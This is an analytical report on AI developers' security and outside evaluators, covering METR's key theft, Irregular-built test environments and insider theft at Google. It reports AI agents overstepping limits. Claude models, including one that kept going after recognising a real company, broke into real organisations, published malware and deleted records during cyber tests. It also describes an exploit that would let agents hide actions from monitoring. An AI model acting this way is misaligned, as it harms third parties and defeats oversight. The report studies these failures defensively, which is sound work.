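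Other government testers found flaws with less help. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the misuse safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in under 12 hours each. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms.

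The 2026 result that comes closest to developers' own security is from Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network that AISI built with a protected research section. AISI asked AI models to take control of that section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

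That sum is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur attacker's whole operation. But an amateur would not normally have a model with its safeguards disabled, as AISI did. The simulated company also had no security staff to respond, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The experiment suggests that attacks on company networks are becoming cheaper, which is a good reason to test AI developers' own networks, but it does not show how well those networks would withstand an attack.

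Outside testing carries its own risks. AISI reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By October it had restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that sends a powerful model to outside testers depends on their containment as well as its own. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to its testing partners.

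### Permission can lapse

Outside testers keep deep access only as long as the developer, and sometimes its government, allows it. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AISI test it first. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further new models from AISI until US authorities had examined them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this report to anonymous sources in Politico.

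By October, the institute was testing the latest models again. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was confident this would continue, but conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on other people's technology must be realistic about how permanent any such outcome is.

Ticong explains that testers who get a model only after its launch can still find flaws, but they miss the period in which the developer could have changed the safeguards before anyone used it. Embedded evaluators would be on site during that period. However, developers also grant their access voluntarily and could end it just as easily. The only testers in these cases who didn't need permission were those who used what any customer or passer-by could reach.

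### What outside testers can reach

The table sorts the main kinds of weakness by whether someone outside the company could find them.

| Weakness | Could an outside tester find it? |
|---|---|
| A server open to the internet | Yes, without any help from the company |
| A flaw in a product or its interfaces | Often with an ordinary account; more easily with early access and design documents |
| A gap in safeguards against misuse | Yes, and faster with prototypes and classifier scores |
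| A flaw in the internal monitoring of AI agents | Only with internal code and documentation |
| Too many people able to copy the weights | Only if the company hands over complete access records |
| Nobody watching staff accounts | Only if the company shares its logs or allows a test from a staff account |
| Staff ignoring written rules | Rarely, because it takes interviews and records of what people actually did |

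OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it encrypts the model's checkpoints and has tightened access to them. However many questions outside testers ask Astra, they cannot tell from its answers how many people can decrypt those files.

Tampering with training data is also hard to check from outside. Research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in October 2025 that poisoning a model's data may be easier than people had believed. Outsiders can contribute a great deal to such general findings, but they would need a particular developer's data, or at least a trustworthy record of who changed it, to discover whether somebody has poisoned it.

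### How much of the benefit needs residence

A claim that embedded evaluators improve security can mix up the effects of their skill, access to information, length of involvement, and physical presence. The 2025 cases separate physical presence from the other three. AISI had the other three without being based at OpenAI, and OpenAI fixed the flaws AISI found.

Large numbers of people can partly make up for a lack of access. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. This shows that outsiders can find flaws of this kind without any special relationship with the developers. It does not show that hijacking is easy, because participants made an average of about 19,000 attempts per model.

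The best comparison from inside a developer is METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

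CAISI could not have found the monitoring flaw by attacking ChatGPT Agent as a customer would, which seems to be mainly because it would not have had the code. Engineers can read code anywhere, but working on site probably helped CAISI get access to it. OpenAI escorted the two researchers and issued them devices that never left the premises, and it might have refused to send the same material to their own offices. On-site work can therefore make a company willing to grant access that it would otherwise withhold, although a secure reading room would provide much of the same advantage without employee-level access.

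Working on site should matter most for learning facts that nobody has written down. A remote reviewer can ask for the list of people allowed to copy the model weights but has to trust that it is complete, while someone who works among the engineers may hear what is missing. No published security fix confirms this advantage yet.

Testers' access and skill therefore account for nearly all of the documented benefit in finding flaws in products, misuse safeguards and exposed servers. A developer that wants fewer such flaws could give a capable outside team early access and a weekly meeting with its engineers, and promise to fix what the team finds. Access to code and staff was essential for internal monitoring, and evaluators may have had to be on site to get it. Neither outside testers nor embedded evaluators have published results on the protection of model weights that would allow a comparison.

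## Breaches that came through evaluators and contractors

There is more public evidence of outsiders weakening security than of embedded evaluators making model weights safer. Several recent failures involve METR, which now has six people inside Anthropic, or Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for the developers' models. Most did limited damage, and the only one in which model weights got out happened in 2023.

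### A stolen key at METR

METR sorts the data it holds into four categories, from least to most sensitive: published material; results and passwords that concern only public models; access to unreleased models or models without safeguards; and highly sensitive information such as architectures, training methods and internal incidents.

In March 2026, a METR researcher without access to the two sensitive categories was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet behind a login page, but the application, which an AI tool had written, had a flaw that silently switched off the login. Anyone could get in for several days. An attacker found the server, took a key to METR's general account for public models, and used it for three weeks.

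METR (2026) puts the value of the stolen usage at about $600,000, or almost $29,000 a day. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so this figure is the commercial value of the usage, not a direct financial loss (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

METR says it took so long to notice partly because its evaluations use enormous amounts of computing and often produce spurious errors, so its staff were used to strange warnings. Its internal dashboard also did not show all users when requests were hitting the provider's limits. METR did not pay for the usage, so no budget ran out, and keys of this kind had no spending limit.

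Many small organisations would discover a theft like this from an invoice, which evaluators using free credits don't receive. Developers that give evaluators free access should probably cap usage themselves and call the evaluator when it jumps.

The thief had the key for three weeks but got only computing time on models that any customer could use. A key to a model without safeguards would have been far more valuable to a criminal, especially for that long.

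Once METR realised that the usage did not come from an evaluation, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials, and told the developer. Its security consultant, Calif, checked for further damage and found none beyond the one key. METR has since tightened its policy on putting its credentials on other people's machines. It now requires a security review before researchers publish an application, and has added spending alerts where providers allow them.

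### The campaign in May

Two months later, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced AI models. They probed METR's public systems, tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords, and used AI agents to automate much of the search for weaknesses.

Around the same time, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could have let a visitor reach unpublished evaluation data. The database behind the site should have contained only material about public models, but someone had accidentally included some data from sensitive ones. METR took the vulnerable part of the site down when it learned of the campaign, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

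The attackers had probed that part of the site in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or took any non-public data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the right files and download them without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This reasoning is plausible, but METR was assessing its own security incident, with help from a consultant it hired. It also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

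METR now keeps its public applications on separate infrastructure, so that a mistake in one of them cannot expose internal data. It has hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. It therefore had no security lead until 2026, although developers trusted it with unreleased models.

### What METR's rules covered

METR published its rules for protecting secrets in February, a few weeks before the first incident. Most of them are careful. Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation may see its answers, and everyone refers to an unreleased model by an animal codename, even when both speakers know which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips, lets only approved software run on its computers, and restricts most services to approved devices.

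The March key was on a personal server, where the controls on METR's own computers did not apply. METR had a SOC 2 certificate of the less demanding kind, which cannot show whether a researcher will later copy a key elsewhere.

But the rule that limited each person's access worked well. The researcher could reach only public models, so the thief was limited to those too. The same rule failed in May because someone had put sensitive data in a database with weaker protection. Sorting information by sensitivity protects it only if people file it correctly, and a small organisation that handles thousands of transcripts will sometimes make mistakes.

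### Test environments that a partner built

Irregular's tests caused harm without anyone breaking in. AI models under test got out of their test environments and attacked real organisations, because the environments were connected to the internet when they should not have been.

Anthropic discovered its cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in total.

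Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic wrote prompts telling the models they had no internet access. The two companies had misunderstood each other about whether the environments were connected to the internet. Neither had noticed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the hosting site's security systems removed it. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

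Anthropic says both companies could have checked the environments' internet connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran, or read the records more thoroughly. Any one of these steps might have been enough, and none required special access to Anthropic's secrets.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, in a set it had wrongly assumed came from runs without internet access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that automated checks flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. According to Anthropic, the same partner had built all four environments.

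Anthropic itself found the fourth incident because METR was going to look, which is modest evidence that the prospect of outside scrutiny improves detection. A company that expected its evaluators to accept a written summary might not have assembled those records.

The later assessment also corrected Anthropic's first account. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' values, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After deeper analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned. METR's agreement to investigate initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it.

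### One supplier, three developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. OpenAI disclosed its case, which is separate from the Hugging Face breach, on 4 August. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, reported that Irregular operated the environments in all these cases. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same problem Anthropic had described.

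Irregular told Semafor that the failure was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained unresolved. The description is fair for Anthropic's cases, since the models used a connection that somebody had left open. But it's not very reassuring, because a simple check should find an open connection.

Developers benefit from sharing a specialist supplier because a company that builds tests for several of them gains experience that none would acquire alone. But a mistake by that supplier can affect several developers at once. If each had used a different supplier, one misconfigured environment would probably have affected only one of them.

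In their Fortune article *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. They want licensed outside organisations to verify developers' safety practices, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would arrange. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went undetected for even longer.

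Both criticisms are reasonable, but independence alone would not have solved the problem. Irregular was already an independent specialist, and it did not notice that its own environments were open. Someone needed to check the connection, and neither company appears to have assigned that job. An embedded evaluator could have asked who had checked it if she reviewed part
-run tests as well as in-house ones.

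These incidents also provide little evidence about the safety of model weights, because Anthropic ran the tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The mistakes harmed unrelated third parties whose systems the models could reach.

### Older leaks

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model under development. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not take it back, whereas METR could cancel its stolen key as soon as it noticed the theft. This difference is the strongest argument for letting evaluators query or inspect a model on the developer's machines without giving them the files.

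Contractors can expose information without access to a model. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that a company working for Anthropic had left a folder publicly accessible online. The folder listed websites that workers could or could not use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused the list, but it gave competitors a small insight into how Anthropic trains its models.

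Safeguards may also fail to cover contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not cover these contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. This was a gap in protection rather than a breach, but as in the Irregular cases, a control that worked for ordinary customers did not apply to people who reached the models another way.

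### RUSI's map of the risks

The most systematic attempt to sort such risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers.

The framework has seven categories of risk:

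- **Model theft:** an attacker copies the weights, or collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** an attacker learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone tampers with the model, its data or its safety controls.
- **Safety bypass:** an attacker gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
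- **Accidental exposure:** somebody releases sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker obtains an evaluator's password or key.
- **Access persistence:** an account keeps working after the evaluation has ended.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They count six types in their summary, but in the body of the report they list seven and rate training data and evaluation data separately. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, medium means the access clearly helps, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table shows the ratings that bear most directly on theft, tampering and exposure. A dash means the framework has no rating.

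| Type of access | Model theft | Manipulation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | – | High | Medium |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| System settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | High | Medium |
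| Tools and test environment | – | – | – | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Even evaluators who can only query the model pose some risk, because a stolen account could help someone imitate it. The ratings also suggest that developers should worry about evaluation results, which many people would consider harmless. A list of recent successful attacks is very useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the flaws.

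The framework proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk, and assigns them either to the developer or to both the developer and the evaluator. For stolen credentials, it recommends hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before the developer grants access. For forgotten accounts, it recommends automatic expiry and a checklist for when an evaluator leaves. To prevent theft, developers can provide environments that block file exports, and contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards.

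METR already required strong authentication when the thief took its key in March, so this control would not have helped. Monitoring for unusual activity might have cut the three weeks to a day or two.

The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues present them as indicative. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that many of their real-world examples did not involve evaluators. Google supported the project financially, though the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Google develops advanced models and decides which outsiders may examine them, so it could benefit from a framework that made access look dangerous. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want the risks managed so that more evaluation can happen.

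A bigger weakness is that the framework concentrates on what people do. It mentions misbehaving models but mostly leaves them out, and the table has no rating for accidental exposure through tools and test environments. Within three months of the framework's publication, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed failures in such environments. The framework also rates access to technical systems, so it is less useful for judging an evaluator who sits in an office, reads internal messages and hears lunch conversations.

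### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents with rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, asks them to commit to the following:

- Tests run in an isolated environment without internet access by default, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its task.
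- Before a test begins, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the environment under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task can be solved, because agents that face an impossible task often look for other routes.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not do. They should say "You should not access the internet" and not "You do not have internet access", since a model may treat a false statement as evidence that nothing around it is real.
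- An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its limits, the monitor ends the test and alerts a person.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and has resumed outside cyber evaluations under them. It has also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape. In later tests, this type of monitor reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation.

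The rules address the failures at Irregular well but barely address the kind at METR. They keep access keys out of the test environment, but they do not cover what an evaluator's employees store on personal servers or how quickly the evaluator must notice a stolen key. The March theft involved public models, so the rules would not have applied to it anyway. Anthropic asks its partners to commit to the practices and promises more rigorous checks on its suppliers, but it has not said how it will verify each partner's compliance.

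OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its testing partners, but it does not appear to have published a comparable list of them. It has, however, been strict with visitors on its own premises.

Anthropic's August post also describes a security effort its own staff began in April. They reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures address theft much more directly than anything in METR's brief, and Anthropic took most of them before July, when it had no embedded evaluators. However, the company does not say how many accounts it removed, and admits the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

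### When observers cost more than they save

Evaluators can reduce one risk while adding another, so a developer needs some idea of where the two balance. The example below uses invented numbers because nobody has published reliable estimates of either effect.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of having its model weights stolen. It brings in six observers, who find enough weaknesses to cut that risk by one percentage point, to 9%. But each observer also gives thieves another way in. The developer is better off only if each observer adds less than about 0.17 percentage points (1 ÷ 6) to the yearly risk, which means causing a theft less often than about once in 600 years of work.

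In general, the break-even for each observer is the original risk, multiplied by the share of it that the observers remove, divided by the number of observers. Changing the assumptions moves it a long way:

| Yearly risk without observers | Share removed by six observers | Gain in percentage points | Break-even per observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A quarter | 2.5 | 0.42 points |
| 10% | A tenth | 1.0 | 0.17 points |
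| 10% | A fiftieth | 0.2 | 0.03 points |
| 2% | A tenth | 0.2 | 0.03 points |

A well-defended developer gains less from each observer, so it should demand more of their security. An observer whose laptop is secure enough for a careless company may add more risk than they remove at a careful one. The share of risk that observers remove matters just as much, and a tenth is probably too high an estimate for evaluators whose published mandates do not cover theft of the weights. If observers never look at weight security and their presence makes nobody more careful, they remove no risk, and any they add leaves the developer less secure.

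The calculation depends heavily on whose computers the observers use. Suppose each of the six adds 0.20 percentage points to the yearly risk when working on her own organisation's devices. Those devices and the organisation's systems account for 0.15 of this, and her account at the developer for 0.05. Together the six add 1.2 points, and the yearly risk rises from 10% to 10.2%, even though the weaknesses they find help to lower it. If the developer instead gives them its own computers and keeps all their working files on its own systems, and this reduces the 0.15 to 0.03, each observer adds 0.08 points. The yearly risk is then about 9.5%, which is lower than it would be without the observers.

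Developer-issued devices help because the company's security staff can update them, watch them for unusual activity and disable them within minutes. An attacker who breaks into the evaluator's home organisation also finds much less to steal. If all six observers instead keep their notes on the same server at their home organisation, one break-in exposes the work of all six, and removing three of them would not make the server any safer.

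METR's incidents in 2026 are an imperfect guide to the risk from its team at Anthropic, because one began on a personal server and the other on METR's own website, while the team at Anthropic uses company computers. They are more relevant to the evaluations METR runs from its own offices, where it holds keys and transcripts from several developers.

When evaluators use company devices, the developer may be able to see what they write and whom they contact. An engineer who wants to report a problem quietly might prefer not to send the report to an evaluator's laptop that her own security department administers. A separate, well-protected channel for such reports would reduce this problem, but it would again put some sensitive information outside the developer's control.

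The devices also don't stop an observer from remembering training methods, so a developer that mainly fears losing its research ideas has to rely more on limiting what it tells observers.

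## Theft and leaks by the developers' own staff

Employees far outnumber observers and, like them, can memorise training methods. Some also know things that developers hide from visitors, such as model architecture. Past thefts and leaks by employees are a good test of how much the presence of other people alone improves security, because an engineer at a large developer works among hundreds of honest colleagues who might notice a theft. In the best-documented case, Google took 19 months to notice the theft.

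### A year of copying at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software for the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential information about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. A jury later convicted him of stealing trade secrets.

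The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes stolen information about Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The charges don't mention model weights. A rival with this information would still have to train its own model, but could much more quickly build a supercomputer for training it.

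The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 files, and its replacement eleven months later mentioned more than 1,000. By June 2026, the government's total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Not all of these were trade secrets. Prosecutors put 105 documents before the jury. Ding argued in a filing that jurors had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026).

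The indictment describes extensive defences at Google, including guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, monitoring of data leaving the network, and logs of file transfers. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as a login from one place and a badge scan in another. Ding got past the monitoring by pasting text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the source (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*).

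The pace may also have helped Ding avoid notice. If spread evenly over the 346 days, 14,000 pages is about 40 a day, which could pass for an engineer's normal reading. During this period, Ding also spent nearly five months in China, where he attended investor meetings for a start-up that had offered him the job of chief technology officer. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

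### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China promoting his own company. Google noticed within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed everything that belonged to Google, but he did not mention the first account.

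Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. Ding had asked the colleague to do this, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as one of his former interns.

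Google's logs had therefore recorded enough to expose the theft long before anyone checked them. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing his statement. If Google had searched his full history on 8 December, it would probably have found the first account before the download.

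The indictment does not mention any colleague reporting him, and the only colleague it describes helped him hide his absence. An embedded evaluator would probably not have caught him either, unless she happened to be reviewing logs of personal uploads.

### How the case ended

In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved Ding had this intent when he copied the files.

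On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. At trial, his lawyer said that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him.

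Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort" at the sentencing. If the ruling's description is more accurate, a disorganised thief went undetected for over a year and a half at one of the world's best-resourced technology companies, and a careful one might have gone undetected for much longer.

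### xAI's suit against a former engineer

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. According to the complaint, he copied the files in late July, and xAI discovered this about two and a half weeks later in a routine review of its security logs.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the company had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it for good in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that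 its engineers knew he might have revealed any. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor has xAI's secrets, according to Konduparty (2026).

These rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and do not decide whether Li took anything. They also suggest that a developer cannot rely on the courts to stop departing staff from taking knowledge with them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported that Lin considered it routine for employers to ask job candidates about past projects and wrote that a stricter rule could make employers liable whenever they asked.

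### Detection lag

Detection lag is the time between a theft and its discovery. It is one of the few outcome measures for which these cases provide figures.

| Event | Start | Discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's first upload | 21 May 2022 | 29 December 2023 | 587 days |
| Last upload to the same account | 2 May 2023 | 29 December 2023 | 241 days |
| Ding's upload to a second account | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | At most 6 days |
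| Li's alleged copying at xAI | Late July 2025 | Mid-August 2025 | About 17 days |

The lag from the first upload shows how long a thief could keep taking files, and the lag from the last upload shows how long he had the complete collection before anyone tried to stop him. Google missed the uploads to one of Ding's accounts for 587 days and caught those to the other within a week, so a single figure for its detection lag would mean very little.

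All these figures come from discovered thefts, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose two thefts begin on the same day in January 2025, and the company discovers one after 30 days and the other after 900. A report at the end of 2026 would include only the first and give an average lag of 30 days, although the true average is 465.

How a company discovered each theft matters, as well as how long it took. xAI describes a routine log review, which the company can repeat. Google found Ding's main theft after learning that he had given a public talk in Beijing, a clue that may not be available in other cases.

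### How insider-threat programmes work

RAND expects an insider-threat programme from SL3 upwards. Such programmes usually combine several controls, because each one stops some thefts and misses others.

Least privilege, which means giving employees access only to what their work requires, limits what each of them can steal, as long as the company removes access when people change jobs. The indictment says that Google restricted the stolen secrets to employees whose work related to them. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Both statements could be true of different files, but if the lawyers were right about even a few dozen, Google was relying on the honesty of a very large number of people. The lawyers also argued that some documents had no confidentiality notice and that nobody seemed to understand the labels. An embedded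 evaluator could have discovered such confusion by asking ten engineers what the labels meant.

Two-person approval is better suited to model weights, which few people have a reason to copy. When an employee requests a copy, the system releases it only after a second authorised person approves from a separate account. A thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Carelessness is the more likely problem, since people approve requests without reading them when they like the colleague who asked. Ding's former intern, for example, scanned Ding's badge for him because he had asked.

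Limits on outbound data also protect weights much better than they protect documents. At 100 kilobytes per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would total 1.4 gigabytes. A cap of one megabyte per second would delay a thief of model weights for weeks, but it would have delayed Ding for about 23 minutes. Blocking uploads to unfamiliar websites might not have stopped him either, because his personal accounts were on Google's own services.

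Logging records who opened, copied or sent each file. It does not stop theft or leaks by itself, but without it investigators cannot tell what a thief took. The logs have to cover every copy of the weights and be inaccessible to the people whose actions they record.

Someone then has to review unusual access, and most of the people flagged will be honest. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, two of whom are stealing, and its software flags 80% of thieves and 1% of honest staff each month. It will flag about 50 honest people and one or two thieves, so a reviewer who accepts every plausible explanation will be right about 97% of the time. Ding's explanation in December 2023 was also plausible. A sensible rule is to search a person's past activity after any alert about copied files, whatever explanation the person gives.

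An observer could check most of these controls if the company let her see the right records.

| Control | Could an observer verify it? | Evidence she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes, if the records are complete | Permissions exported directly from the storage systems, including automated accounts, with reasons for a random sample |
| Two-person approval | Yes | A live request that fails without a second person; the approval log; a list of emergency accounts that bypass the rule |
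| Limits on outbound data | Mostly | Network settings, and a staged transfer of harmless files by several routes, including copy and paste |
| Logging | Yes, at little cost | The entries for something she did herself, and the names of people who can delete entries |
| Review of unusual access | Partly | A random sample of past alerts, showing who closed each one, when and why |

Reviews of alerts are the hardest to verify because a theft that triggers no alert leaves nothing to sample. Old alerts also contain accusations against named employees, most of them innocent, so a company would have a fair reason to remove the names before showing the alerts to a visitor. The rest of the evidence is less sensitive, but even METR's access at Anthropic may not cover it.

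### Employees who raise the alarm

Staff are also the people most likely to know when a security control is official policy but isn't applied in practice. Whether they report it depends on what they think will happen to them if they do, and OpenAI's history gives them some reason to hesitate.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because no customer information was involved, and did not inform the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

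The intrusion shows that algorithmic insights can leak without anyone accessing the weights. It also gives OpenAI a security reason to deny its assessors access to internal messages, though those messages could contain evidence that staff ignore an alarm.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers OpenAI dismissed over alleged leaks in 2024, says he was really dismissed for raising security concerns. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against foreign spies was badly insufficient. He said he shared it with board members after a serious security incident, and the company's personnel department reprimanded him. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of giving him another warning. He said the alleged leak was a planning document that he had sent to three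 outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details.

OpenAI denied this, telling The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and informed the board before he joined. As with the three dismissals of October 2026, outsiders have not seen enough to decide who is right. Aschenbrenner's colleagues could not be sure either, so an employee with a similar memo has to plan for the possibility that he was telling the truth.

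### Legal protection for those who report

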